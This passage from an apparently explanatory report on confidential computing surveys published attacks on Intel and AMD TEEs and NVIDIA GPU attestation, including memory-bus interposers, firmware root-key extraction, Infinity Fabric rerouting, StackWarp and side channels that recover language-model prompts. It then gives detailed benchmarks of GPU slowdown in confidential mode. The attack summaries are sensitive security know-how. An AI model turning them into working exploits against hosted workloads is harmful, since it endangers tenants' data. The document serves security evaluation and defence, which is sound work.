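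The forgery also undermines the GPU's attestation. Chuang and colleagues took a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer and presented it as their own. Only the confidential virtual machine could confirm that the GPU was attached to it, and this virtual machine was fake. They demonstrated the attack on a service that hosts programmers' notebooks and on a front end for a language model, both of which used dstack, a toolkit for running containers inside TDX. Both passed NVIDIA's checks while their work ran outside any TEE.

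Replacing Intel's stolen keys would not always repair the damage. Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps its users' data private, shares one master key among all the computers that process its transactions. Chuang and colleagues used their interposer to extract one computer's own key from an SGX enclave, then used that key to obtain the master key, without needing to forge a report. A hospital whose servers all shared one decryption key would face the same problem, because an attacker would need to compromise only one.

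Attestation also relies on digital signatures. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement on weaknesses in current cryptography without naming any algorithms, so it is unknown whether those weaknesses affect attestation.

### WireTap, Battering RAM and DDRop

TEE.fail extended WireTap, a September 2025 attack on SGX, from DDR4 server memory to the newer DDR5. This mattered because the machines that run TDX use DDR5. Both attacks record ciphertext without changing it.

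Battering RAM, published at about the same time, changes what the processor reads. Its interposer makes two memory addresses lead to the same place, so an attacker can copy ciphertext from one region to another or put old ciphertext back. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, explains that the device does this only after start-up, when the server has finished checking for duplicate addresses. The researchers used it to read and change an SGX enclave's memory on Intel machines and to falsify SEV-SNP attestation on AMD machines.

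The DDRop attack, from September 2026, discards data on its way to memory, so the processor later reads the old value. SEV-SNP's reverse map table stops a hostile hypervisor from restoring old data, but it can't detect that new data never reached the memory module. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the researchers took full control of virtual machines protected by TDX and could forge their attestation. The effect on SEV-SNP was more limited.

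| Attack | Memory | Cost of equipment | What the equipment does | TEEs affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | About $1,000 | Records ciphertext | SGX |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under $50 | Redirects reads and writes | SGX, SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Records ciphertext | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP |
| DDRop | DDR5 | Under $200 | Discards writes | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP |

None of these attacks takes long once the attacker has the equipment. Estimates for TEE.fail range from three minutes, in a news report quoted in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025), to about 15 minutes, in the blockchain engineer's post.

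### Extracting the root key seed from AMD's Milan processors

In May 2026, Shen and Qin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences showed in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* that an attacker can forge AMD's attestation reports without physical access to the server. They extracted the secret from which an EPYC Milan processor derives its attestation keys. Milan was the first EPYC generation to support SEV-SNP.

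AMD had designed those keys to survive a break-in. The Secure Processor starts with a root seed, unique to each chip, and hashes it repeatedly. The older the firmware, the more times it hashes. In simplified form, firmware version *v* receives

seed(*v*) = H^(255 − *v*)(root seed)

where H is a hash function that nobody can feasibly reverse. Version 4 can compute the seed for version 3 by hashing once more, but version 3 can't work backwards to the seed for version 4. An attacker who reinstalls old, faulty firmware should therefore be able to forge reports only for that version or earlier ones, which a careful customer rejects.

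Shen and Qin defeated this design by combining two flaws. In 2021, AMD disclosed a weakness in how Milan decrypts its firmware, but nobody had published a way to exploit it until Shen and Qin did. They used it to run their own code on the Secure Processor. The faulty code is permanently built into the chip, so an attacker can always reinstall the old firmware and use the flaw again. AMD's fix relied on the chain of hashes to make doing so useless.

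The other flaw broke the chain by exposing the root seed, which is stored in fuses, tiny components that the manufacturer sets permanently. AMD stopped software from reading these fuses after start-up but not from changing them, which gave Shen and Qin two ways to work out the seed. They could then forge reports for any firmware version, including ones that AMD has not yet released.

The attacker needs full control of the host and must be able to replace the server's firmware, which administrators can do remotely. Milan's successors check the firmware again after decrypting it, so the 2021 flaw doesn't affect them. The researchers tested only Milan, so they did not establish whether the fuses in newer chips have the same weakness.

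AMD replied in April that it saw no need to act, because the attack depends on a flaw it had already disclosed. This reasoning is unconvincing, because the chain of hashes exists to protect customers when old firmware fails, so it should stop an attack that starts with old firmware. The hospital would be wise not to send records to Milan servers unless it has other reasons to trust the operator.

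### Fabricked and the weaknesses of start-up

The Secure Processor sets up SEV-SNP's protections while the server starts, and it depends on hardware that the operator's software helps to configure. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) exploits this dependence by changing the routes in the Infinity Fabric, the network inside AMD's chips that carries data between the cores, the Secure Processor and memory. The Secure Processor then treats the protections as correctly set up when they are not.

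A hostile operator could then read and change everything in the hospital's virtual machine and forge its attestation report. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* reports that the attack works every time and needs neither physical access nor a program inside the victim's machine. It affects Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors, and AMD has released a firmware fix.

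The fix dealt with one case of a wider problem. *Staleus* (2026) describes how to make the Secure Processor and the main cores read different versions of the same memory, which again gives the hypervisor access to a fully attested virtual machine. *BreakFAST* (2026) causes the Secure Processor to make privileged changes for the attacker. In *Mior* (2026), the attacker reroutes the Secure Processor's reads and writes to a device the attacker controls. Start-up checks pass, but the real memory never receives its protections.

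Mior became widely known in November 2026 along with a separate attack, Skyfall. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), an attacker must control the hypervisor and the BIOS, the firmware that starts the server, to use Mior, but only the hypervisor to use Skyfall. Skyfall samples readable data that a confidential virtual machine leaves in the processor's cache. AMD's first fixes for both attacks were dated 12 August, but it planned to send server makers further firmware in November for Skyfall and in December for Mior. Server makers must then release updates and operators must install them, so some machines will stay vulnerable for months.

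### StackWarp

In January 2026, researchers at the CISPA security institute in Germany disclosed StackWarp, an attack that lets a hostile hypervisor change what a program does inside a confidential virtual machine. Programs keep temporary data in an area of memory called the stack, and a register called the stack pointer holds the current position in it. The hypervisor can shift this pointer by setting an undocumented control bit, which makes the program use the wrong data or jump to the wrong instruction.

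The hypervisor can do this only by running a program alongside the victim on the same processor core, using the core-sharing feature that Amazon turns off on Lambda. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) reports that the team recovered a private key from a single faulty signature, bypassed password checks and ran its own code in the virtual machine's kernel. An operator who controls the kernel could read every record the drug checker handles.

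The researchers found the flaw in all generations from Zen 1 to Zen 5. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* lists the first two generations of EPYC as unaffected, presumably because they don't support SEV-SNP. AMD rates the severity as low or medium, depending on the version of the scoring system. Its rating assumes no loss of confidentiality, which is hard to reconcile with the theft of a private key.

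AMD released new microcode, the processor's internal instructions, in July 2025, six months before the disclosure. It has also published the lowest safe microcode version for most of the affected processors. The attestation report includes the server's microcode version, so the hospital can reject servers with these processors if they lack the fix. Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues (2026) warn in *StackWarp* that leaving core sharing on undermines SEV-SNP's protection against tampering. The hospital should therefore also ask for core sharing to be turned off, although this reduces processing capacity.

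| Attack | Processors affected | Access needed | What the attacker gains | AMD's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root seed extraction | EPYC Milan | Host software and server firmware | Forged reports for any version | No action |
| Fabricked | Zen 3 to Zen 5 | Host software during start-up | Reading, changing and forging | Firmware fix |
| StackWarp | EPYC Milan and later | Hypervisor and a shared core | Control of the virtual machine's kernel | Microcode from July 2025 |
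| Mior | AMD EPYC | Hypervisor and BIOS | Reading, changing and forging | Firmware from August 2026 |
| Skyfall | AMD EPYC | Hypervisor | Reading | Microcode from August 2026 |

Most of these attacks target AMD, but that doesn't show that Intel's TDX is safer. Several of the AMD attacks come from a single line of research into its Infinity Fabric, and attacks using memory interposers have broken both companies' products.

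### Recovering prompts from memory access patterns

An operator can also learn about a computation without breaking its encryption or forging anything, because the hypervisor can still see which pages of memory a virtual machine uses. AMD's *TDXRay* describes a research tool that runs on the host and shows this activity in much finer detail. It combines four techniques to trace a TDX virtual machine both by page and by cache line, a unit of memory that is usually 64 bytes long. The tool recovers the pattern of memory accesses but not the contents of the memory.

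A pattern can be enough to reconstruct a language model's text. In *SparSEEty*, Jo, Park and colleagues (2026) recovered both the prompts and the answers of models running inside TDX. They measured accuracy with BLEU, which rates how closely one text matches another from 0 to 1. Every model and dataset they tested scored above 0.95, so an attacker could read almost all of a hospital's prompt, for example.

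The attack exploits the way some server software saves time by skipping the weights of inactive neurons, the small units inside a language model. In the models Jo and colleagues examined, a typical neuron is active for only 1.5% to 26% of tokens. Different text activates different neurons, so the server reads different weights, and the hypervisor can detect the difference.

The researchers ran their own copy of the model to turn these patterns back into words. At each position, they tried words from most to least likely and kept the first one that would have produced the observed pattern. Because language is predictable, they needed to watch only 100 neurons, at most 0.028% of those in the relevant layers. Watching them slowed the service by 3.7% to 7.2%, which a customer could easily mistake for normal variation.

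The attack works only if the model runs on an ordinary processor, the software skips inactive neurons, and the attacker has the model's original weights. The hospital in the example uses a GPU and a secret model, so the demonstrated attack would not work against it. A smaller clinic that ran a freely available model on a rented TDX server might be exposed. Adapting the model privately would not protect the clinic if it used the common method of adding a small set of extra weights. Jo and colleagues recovered text from such a model by watching 400 neurons, without knowing the extra weights.

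AMD reviewed TDXRay and found no new flaw in its products, because its threat model for SEV-SNP already excludes side channels of this kind. It advises programmers to write code whose behaviour doesn't depend on secret data, but the behaviour of a server that skips inactive neurons does. The clinic could turn this optimisation off, but it would lose much of the saving that made running on an ordinary processor attractive. In one model, the saving was 32% of the computation.

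### The dispute over physical attacks

Intel and AMD have both responded to the physical attacks by saying that such attacks are out of scope. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research doesn't change the company's position, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations for this reason. Both companies had stated these limits in documents published years earlier.

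The researchers object that many customers use TEEs because they don't trust the operator. Some blockchain networks let anyone join with a server that passes attestation, wherever it is, so the operator is a stranger with unlimited physical access and often a financial motive. One system that Chuang and colleagues attacked, BuilderNet, helps assemble blocks of transactions for Ethereum. They showed that a dishonest operator could profit by trading ahead of its users without anyone noticing.

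Schneier also argues that secure enclaves are supposed to resist attackers with physical access. The disagreement is partly about marketing. The news report *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) counted more than a dozen organisations whose assurances about TEEs were confusing, misleading or false. It also notes that some services add their own protections. Meta said its use of SEV-SNP for WhatsApp would stop a TEE.fail attacker from impersonating its servers, but didn't dispute that the attack could take secrets from AMD's TEE.

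Companies sometimes fix flaws even when they consider the attack "out of scope". In December 2025 AMD released firmware to fix a flaw that allowed another physical attack, this one on its Secure Processor, although AMD also places that attack outside its threat model in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*. But new firmware can't change how an existing chip encrypts memory, so the vendors could have done little about TEE.fail even if they had accepted responsibility.

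The vendors' position is reasonable for a hospital that rents servers in a large data centre. Guards, cameras and access controls make it difficult to install an interposer unnoticed, and several employees would probably have to know. The position is much less reasonable if the developer installs its model on the hospital's own servers, because the hospital would need little more than equipment costing under $1,000 to extract the weights.

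### Better memory encryption

Mixing a fresh random value or counter into every write would stop equal data from producing equal ciphertext, but the value for each block has to be stored and checked, which takes memory and time. Intel's earlier SGX chips for personal computers had stronger encryption but protected no more than 512 MB, while servers need to protect 1 TB or more. Chuang and colleagues say that using fresh values efficiently at that scale needs more research.

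Randomness would also leave part of the problem unsolved, because the four physical attacks exploit different gaps.

| Protection | What it prevents | Attacks it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh randomness | Recognising repeated data | WireTap, TEE.fail |
| Integrity check | Altering data or moving it to another address | Part of Battering RAM |
| Freshness check | Restoring or keeping old data | Part of Battering RAM, DDRop |

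Intel's recent Xeon processors offer an integrity mode, which Intel recommends using to defend against attacks like Battering RAM. This mode doesn't protect against equipment that only records traffic. An integrity check alone also wouldn't catch DDRop, because an old value still matches its old check code.

Programmers can imitate randomness in software by placing a changing counter beside each piece of sensitive data. One version of this stopgap, quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier's post, adds a 64-bit counter to every 64 bits of data, which doubles the memory needed. This might be worthwhile for a few cryptographic keys but hardly for a model's weights.

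### Approved processors and Proof of Cloud

Existing chips will keep their weak encryption, but customers can restrict which chips they accept. The hospital could list the processors it knows to be in a secure building and reject reports from all others. A key stolen from a server in someone's garage would then be useless. The blockchain engineer found that every network that published a response to the attacks already had such controls or added them.

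The security of a list of approved processors depends on the person who maintains it. If someone attacks a listed processor and steals its key, they can use the key anywhere until the hospital removes that processor from the list. The list also offers little protection against software attacks such as Fabricked, which the operator could carry out on approved machines in its own data centre. A stolen key would be less useful if each machine also had to satisfy a second, independent root of trust, as Apple's service requires.

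Most customers can't inspect data centres, so researchers have proposed Proof of Cloud, cryptographic evidence that a machine belongs to a known provider. *Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) compares two designs. In Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement, the provider signs a statement that a processor with a certain identity is part of its fleet, and the customer checks that the attestation report contains the same identity. Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA) also uses a separate security chip on the server to check that the hypervisor is the expected one.

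Intel's design is simpler and easier to install than DCEA, but it covers less, leaving out the host's software. Both authors work with Flashbots, the company behind DCEA, but acknowledge that Intel's design may be enough in an ordinary cloud, where one company runs everything or contracts bind the parties. The hospital's situation fits that description fairly well.

Neither design detects when someone moves a machine. A dishonest employee could take an endorsed server out of the building, and it would keep passing the check until the endorsement expired or the provider updated its records. The check establishes who owns a machine, whereas the methods governments are considering for export control measure where a chip is.

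Adoption was still at an early stage in 2026. A group of blockchain projects runs a scheme also called Proof of Cloud, but only its most basic level works. At that level, people confirm in person that a provider controls particular hardware. According to the engineer's post, the tools for Intel's endorsements had not shipped, and nobody had announced an equivalent for AMD. Microsoft's Azure already signed a statement that a virtual machine was running in its cloud, but Google offered no such proof for TDX.

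Google has since closed part of this gap. Flashbots describes a public registry where anyone can look up the processor identity in a TDX report and learn whether the machine is Google's. The hospital's software could check the registry automatically before sending a record, and a forger using a key from a machine that isn't Google's would fail the check. The check still depends on Google keeping its registry accurate and its technicians honest, so the hospital again has to trust the operator.

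## How much speed confidential mode costs

Confidential mode hardly slows a GPU's arithmetic. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) ran 96,000 matrix multiplications in a row on an NVIDIA B300, a Blackwell GPU, and confidential mode added 0.12% to the running time. The delays come from communication, when the CPU sends work to the GPU or GPUs exchange results. A language model in confidential mode can lose from about 1% to nearly half of its speed, depending on how often this communication happens.

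### A charge per command and a charge per byte

The most detailed measurements are in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, published in August 2026. Khan, Asad and Grunseid switched protection on and off on one server with eight B200 GPUs and Intel processors. They work for Confidential AI, which sells confidential computing and has an interest in low figures. They split the cost into two parts:

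added time ≈ (commands sent to the GPU × fixed charge) + (bytes sent between GPUs × encryption charge)

The fixed delay arises because a GPU runs only on commands from the processor, and generating one token takes a long series of them, such as "multiply these two matrices". In confidential mode, each command must go through encryption and the staging buffer, and the setup takes about as long for a small command as for a large one. The delay therefore matters less when each command gives the GPU more work, as when the server is answering many requests at once.

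The slowdown from encryption occurs only when a model is spread over several Blackwell GPUs, which encrypt the data they exchange over NVLink. More requests mean more data to encrypt, so this slowdown doesn't shrink as the server gets busier.

### One step of text generation

Khan and colleagues tested the fixed charge with a small program that imitates one step of text generation and sends the GPU 181 commands. They put the charge at about 12 microseconds per command, which predicts a delay of

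181 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

In confidential mode, the measured step took 6.36 milliseconds instead of 2.64, an increase of 3.7 milliseconds that made it 2.41 times as long. They attribute the whole slowdown to a fixed delay of 12 microseconds per command, but their formula leaves 1.5 milliseconds unexplained. Most likely, 12 microseconds is too low for this test, since the full slowdown spread over 181 commands comes to about 20 microseconds each. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, measured a similar delay on a B300, where issuing a command took 26 microseconds instead of 7.4.

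The remedy is to send fewer commands. NVIDIA's software can record a series of commands as a CUDA graph, which the processor starts with a single command. When the whole step was recorded as one graph, confidential mode increased its time only from 2.50 to 2.59 milliseconds, or about 4%.

Real services rarely get that close, because most serving software (the program that runs the model and schedules requests) records a step in pieces. Khan and colleagues ran a 9-billion-parameter model on vLLM, a popular serving program, and found that it still sent about 185 commands per step. Each step took 2.28 milliseconds longer in confidential mode, almost exactly what 185 delays of 12 microseconds would add, and throughput fell by a third.

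Yin and Wang, who work for Phala, another confidential-computing company, give a different explanation. They recorded what vLLM was doing on a B300 while it lost 26% of its throughput. Nearly all the lost time came from six small copies per step, which moved lists of positions into newly reserved memory. Each copy took about 1.4 milliseconds instead of 0.03. They found no sign that the commands themselves were responsible. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* supports Khan and colleagues, identifying the delay in submitting commands as often the larger source of overhead.

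Both accounts fit their own measurements closely, and because the tests used different models and GPUs, each may be right about its own case. In both accounts, the number of trips between processor and GPU matters far more than the amount of data. Khan and colleagues found that encryption itself used only 0.5% of the processor's time during text generation.

### Software that waits unnecessarily

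Serving software normally saves time by preparing the next step while the GPU's latest token is being copied back to the processor. In confidential mode, the software has to wait for the copy to finish, so the next step starts late and the GPU sits idle.

On one B200, this reduced the throughput of a model with 8 billion parameters by 34% to 39% with SGLang, another common serving program. With 64 requests in progress, the GPU was busy 57% of the time instead of 74%. A much larger model lost only 1.7% to 2.8% on the same software, because its design rules out overlapping even without protection.

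Programmers can fix this by moving the copy to a separate thread, so the main program doesn't wait for it. With that change and some smaller ones, a model with 72 billion parameters ran within 1% of its unprotected speed at most loads. Across ten combinations of prompt and answer length, the median loss was 1.2% and the largest was 6.5%. The larger model would have lost less than the small one even without these changes, because its steps take longer. But in another single-GPU test, moving the copy cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, which matched the unprotected speed.

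vLLM users can also turn the overlapping off with one setting. Yin and Wang found that this raised confidential throughput from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second, and they put the remaining cost of protection at about 1%. That figure compares two servers that both have overlapping turned off. An unprotected server would leave it on and produce 4,522 tokens per second, so the hospital would really give up about 9%.

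Speculative decoding, another popular shortcut, can increase the delay from confidential mode. The server guesses several tokens ahead and then checks them together, which takes extra trips between the processor and GPU. Verma and Drean found that it raised the delay on a single Blackwell GPU from 21–26% to about 70%.

### Models that need several GPUs

If the model is too large for one GPU, the developer can split it across several, commonly with tensor parallelism. Each GPU computes part of every layer, and the GPUs combine their results before starting the next layer. On the B200s, encryption cut the speed of these exchanges by 10% to 18%. Short messages were slowed more, taking 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7.

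Encryption doesn't fully explain this slowdown. Verma and Drean found an extra delay of 10 to 15 microseconds per exchange between GPUs on Blackwell, but also 9 to 13 microseconds on the older H200, which doesn't encrypt NVLink. They suspect that NVIDIA's closed firmware does extra work before each exchange. The two-part formula is too simple because it leaves out this fixed delay.

In confidential mode, Blackwell GPUs also can't save time by having the switch that connects them add up their results in transit. The switch is outside the protected area and can't read encrypted data, so the GPUs have to do the addition themselves.

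Even so, the loss can be small. Khan and colleagues ran MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion parameters, across all eight B200s with their software fixes applied. With 32 concurrent requests, 1,024-token prompts and 2,048-token answers, confidential mode reduced throughput by 3.6% in one set of five runs and 2.8% in another. On four GPUs the loss was 1.5%, and the four produced 94% as many tokens as the eight. An operator with eight GPUs would therefore produce more tokens by running two copies of this model, on four GPUs each, than one copy on all eight.

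The length of the answer made the largest difference.

| Tokens in each answer | Throughput lost on eight B200s |
|---|---|
| 256 | 14.4% |
| 512 | 10.1% |
| 1,024 | 7.0% |
| 2,048 | 1.1% |

The server reads a prompt in one pass, during which the GPUs exchange results for all its tokens at once, and encryption noticeably slows this large exchange. Generating the answer needs only small exchanges, so a long answer spreads the initial delay over more tokens. The hospital's drug checker benefits little from this because it reads a long record and writes a short warning.

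Dividing the model differently among GPUs may reduce the loss of speed. With tensor parallelism and 256-token answers, the loss grew from 9.0% to 14.5% as prompts lengthened from about 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. In a second test, each GPU handled the attention layers for its own requests, and the loss shrank from 11.1% to 1.9%. Khan and colleagues attribute the difference to how the work was divided, but the tests also used different models and numbers of GPUs, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

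In their summary, protection slows a well-configured server by about 1% to 3% and a badly configured one by 30% to 40%. Verma and Drean, whose company Tinfoil runs a confidential AI service, also measured a delay of about 1% on a B300 with software that NVIDIA had adapted. NVIDIA advertises up to 98% of normal speed, and its own results for a 397-billion-parameter model show losses of 1.0% to 7.5%.

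Confidential mode didn't raise power use on the B200s, and it reserved only 0.7 GB of each GPU's memory. Most of the throughput figures come from single runs, which varied by about two percentage points. Khan and colleagues compared a confidential virtual machine with an ordinary one, so the figures exclude the overhead of virtualisation itself. They didn't test AMD processors or services that process prompts on one server and generate answers on another.

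### Training on one server

Khan and colleagues report that training on eight GPUs takes about 10% to 13% longer in confidential mode. A training step on a dense model, one that uses all its weights for every token, went from 13.95 to 15.8 seconds. The delay comes from encrypted exchanges between GPUs. The extra time per command hardly matters because each training step contains so much arithmetic.

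That range leaves out their worst result, which came from training the same model with 8-bit numbers, which take up less memory. Confidential mode lengthened each of those training steps from 14.5 to 18.0 seconds, or 24%. They attribute this to shorter steps, which make the encrypted traffic a larger share of the total, but their 8-bit steps were slightly longer than the ordinary ones even without protection. They recommend 16-bit numbers for confidential training.

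Verma and Drean found larger losses when they adapted existing models, which is what the hospital wants to do.

| Model and GPUs | What the training changed | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B on eight H200s | All weights | 18.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B on eight H200s | A small set of added weights | 32.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B on eight B300s | All weights | 21.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B on eight B300s | A small set of added weights | 29.7% |

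Training a small set of added weights, a method called LoRA, needs less arithmetic per step than full training but much of the same communication, so protection slows it by a larger proportion. If the hospital adapted the Llama model this way and the job took ten hours without protection, it would take about 14 hours with it. A ten-hour full training job would take a little under 13. LoRA would usually still be cheaper, though by less than the hospital might expect.

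### Two studies of the H100

Many operators still use the H100, the GPU in the hospital's original setup. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) of Anonym, part of Mozilla, tested one on Google Cloud for *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. They sent requests at a steady rate to two models, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, and measured how long users waited for the first token. Confidential mode increased the average wait by 21.8% for Mistral and 27.8% for Qwen.

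The reported throughput gaps, 17.7% for Mistral and 21.1% for Qwen, are percentages of the lower throughput in confidential mode. Measured against normal throughput, the losses were 15.0% for Mistral and 17.5% for Qwen.

Wang and colleagues also raised the load until both servers were overloaded. The confidential Qwen server peaked at 0.84 requests per second with 32 requests in progress, while the ordinary one peaked at 1.01 with about 40. At 32 requests, the median wait for a first token was 20.8 seconds on the confidential server and 2.9 seconds on the ordinary one. The gap was large because only the confidential server was overloaded at that point, and it fell to 9.7% once both were. A doctor using the system at a busy moment would still notice the delay. They advise operators to start with 15% to 25% spare capacity, then test with their own traffic.

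Chrapek, Copik and colleagues at ETH Zurich found a much smaller slowdown in *Confidential LLM Inference*. They ran Llama2 7B on an H100 rented from Microsoft's Azure, and confidential mode reduced throughput by 4% to 8%. The slowdown shrank as they processed more requests together or used longer prompts.

### Why the results differ

| Study | GPUs | Conditions | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
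| Khan and colleagues | One B200 | Small model, unmodified SGLang | 34–39% |
| Khan and colleagues | Eight B200s | Large model, adapted SGLang, long answers | About 3% |
| NVIDIA | B300 server | Large model, adapted SGLang | 1.0–7.5% |
| Yin and Wang | One B300 | Several models, unmodified vLLM | 13–28% |
| Verma and Drean | Eight B300s | Large model, unmodified vLLM | 30–48% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Steady stream of requests | 15.0–17.5% |
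| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100 | Llama2 7B, requests in batches | 4–8% |

Software accounts for most of the spread in slowdowns on Blackwell. Every low figure comes from a serving program adapted to confidential mode, and the high ones come from unmodified programs. The hospital should therefore ask which version an operator runs before relying on any advertised figure.

The loss of speed also depends on model size, though the number of parameters can be a misleading measure of it. On a single H200, Verma and Drean measured a loss of 8% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 1% for one with 70 billion, since the larger model gives the GPU more work per command. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found that Qwen3-30B-A3B lost more than Mistral, which has fewer parameters. But Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters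 for each token, so it does less work per token than Mistral. Yin and Wang also found larger losses for mixture-of-experts models (about 25% to 28%) than for dense ones (13% to 14%).

Faster GPUs lose a larger percentage of their speed in confidential mode, because they finish the arithmetic sooner while the fixed overhead stays almost the same. In Yin and Wang's tests, the same software lost about 10% of its speed on an RTX PRO 6000 and 26% on the much faster B300.

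The effect of load depends on the software. With unmodified vLLM on eight B300s, confidential mode more than doubled the time between tokens for a single request, but added only 49% with 32 longer requests in progress. On the adapted B200 server, the loss rose from nothing at eight requests to about 5% at 64, as the encrypted traffic grew. A lightly loaded server may lose little or no throughput. When Yin and Wang limited a B300 to 1.19 requests per second, its throughput fell by only 1.1% because it had spare capacity.

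None of this fully explains why the two H100 studies differ. Mistral-7B and Llama2 7B are about the same size, yet one lost 15% and the other at most 8%. The host processors and the way requests arrived also differed, and Wang and colleagues didn't trace where the time went. Their figure is safer for planning because their steady stream of separate requests is closer to how a hospital would use the service.

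Some published figures also include loading the model, which confidential mode slows much more than running it. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) found that H100 throughput was 45% to 70% higher without confidential mode, but the server in that study repeatedly unloaded one model and loaded another.

### Turning a percentage into GPUs

If protection cuts each GPU's throughput by 17.5%, as it did for Qwen, buying 17.5% more GPUs isn't enough, because the new ones are slower too. A service that needs 100 GPUs without protection would need

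100 ÷ (1 − 0.175) ≈ 121.2

or 122 GPUs in practice. With 118, it would fall almost 3% short. The 21.1% that Wang and colleagues report is this extra capacity, which makes it the more useful number for a buyer.

A workload that needs 100 GPUs without confidential mode would need 164 if bad configuration reduced its speed by 39%, and 104 if the loss were 3%.

A single hospital pays for whole GPUs, so the same percentage slowdown could add nothing to its bill or double it. If its one GPU is busy 70% of the time at the peak, a 17.5% loss of speed raises that to 85%, and the hospital needs no new hardware. If the GPU is already busy 90% of the time, it can no longer handle all the work, and the hospital has to rent a second.

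### Running the model without a GPU

A small model can also run on an ordinary server processor inside a TEE. Chrapek and colleagues tested this on Intel processors with AMX, built-in circuits for multiplying matrices. With Llama2 7B on one processor, SGX reduced throughput by about 5% to 6% and TDX by 5.5% to 11%, compared with running directly on the machine. Part of the TDX loss comes from using a virtual machine, which lowered throughput by 2% to 5% even without protection. Each token still took less than 200 milliseconds, roughly the time a person needs to read a word.

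A larger model, Llama2 70B, didn't fit in the memory attached to one processor, and on two it missed the 200-millisecond target. Even with smaller models, using two processors raised the speed loss under TDX to between 12% and 24% and made SGX up to 230% slower. The link between the processors encrypts everything that crosses it, and data crossed it more often than necessary because Intel's software ignored instructions about which processor's memory to use.

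For light use, a CPU can be cheaper than a GPU. Chrapek and colleagues compared the cost of generating a million tokens with Llama2 7B, using Google Cloud's discounted prices for spare machines. The confidential H100 GPU cost up to twice as much as the CPU when the server handled one request at a time, because most of the GPU's computing capacity went unused. The difference disappeared at 128 requests at a time.

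The GPU becomes the cheaper option much sooner when prompts are long. With four requests at a time, doubling the prompt length turned the CPU's 86% price advantage into a 10% disadvantage. A clinic that asks a small model short questions might save money with a CPU, but the hospital's drug checker, which processes whole patient records, would probably be cheaper to run on a GPU.

Chrapek and colleagues also consider the processor more secure, because it encrypts its memory and the H100 doesn't. The TEE.fail attack, published a month after their study, got around such encryption, which weakens their argument. A confidential GPU also depends on a processor's TEE, so the hospital would be exposed to TEE.fail with either choice.

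## Serverless functions and multi-server jobs inside trusted execution environments

Protecting serverless functions or multi-server jobs takes more than switching on a setting. The slowdowns measured so far come from servers that had already started, passed attestation and loaded their model, but a serverless platform repeats those steps whenever it creates a new environment. A large cluster job needs many confidential virtual machines at once, and they must exchange data without exposing it.

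### Slow starts and unshared memory

Suppose the hospital divides its drug check into small functions, such as one that reads the prescription and one that looks up allergies, and the operator runs each in its own confidential virtual machine. In *Confidential Serverless Computing*, Sabanic, Misono and colleagues (2025) found that a confidential virtual machine on an AMD server took about 8.3 seconds to start, compared with 3.7 for an ordinary one. The extra time goes mainly to preparing encrypted memory and measuring the software. Many serverless functions finish in less time than a confidential virtual machine takes to start.

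Memory is a bigger problem. Running 500 copies of an empty Python function took about 168 GB in confidential virtual machines (336 MB each) and 8.5 GB in microVMs (17 MB each). Part of the gap arises because Linux can keep a single copy of memory pages that are identical across ordinary virtual machines. It can't do this for confidential virtual machines, because each encrypts its memory with its own key, which makes identical pages look different. The processor also had only 509 encryption keys for virtual machines, so the server could not have run many more functions this way even with unlimited memory.

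The memory comparison makes confidential virtual machines look worse than they would on AWS Lambda, where Amazon already does not merge pages that belong to different tenants. *Performance Study of Serverless Workloads in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Niroula, Shan and Ding, 2026) measured the effect of merging separately. Four virtual machines running an image-recognition model used about 4 GB with merging, 9.2 GB without it and 10 GB when they were confidential. For a trivial function, the figures were 2.3, 4.4 and 5.2 GB. Confidential virtual machines therefore needed only about 9% to 18% more memory in these tests than ordinary ones without merging.

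Some functions also run more slowly after they have started. When a virtual processor has nothing to do, it hands control to the hypervisor, and on Intel machines the TDX module must hide the virtual machine's data at each handover. Programs whose threads often wait for one another cause these handovers constantly. In one of Niroula and colleagues' tests, recognising an image took 348 milliseconds in a confidential virtual machine and 201 in an ordinary one. When they made idle processors run in a loop instead of handing over control, the times fell to 32 and 31 milliseconds. The loop wastes processor time that other tenants could use, so a serverless operator would not want to leave it on.

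Serverless pricing can make this worse because many platforms give a function more virtual processors when the customer pays for more memory, and the function's software may then start more threads. In a confidential virtual machine with 22 virtual processors, the extra threads made image recognition about 3.5 times slower, while on an ordinary machine they made it slightly faster. The hospital should test its functions with fewer threads before paying for a larger size. Several functions that mainly calculated or used the disk lost less than 10% of their speed.

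### Many functions inside one confidential virtual machine

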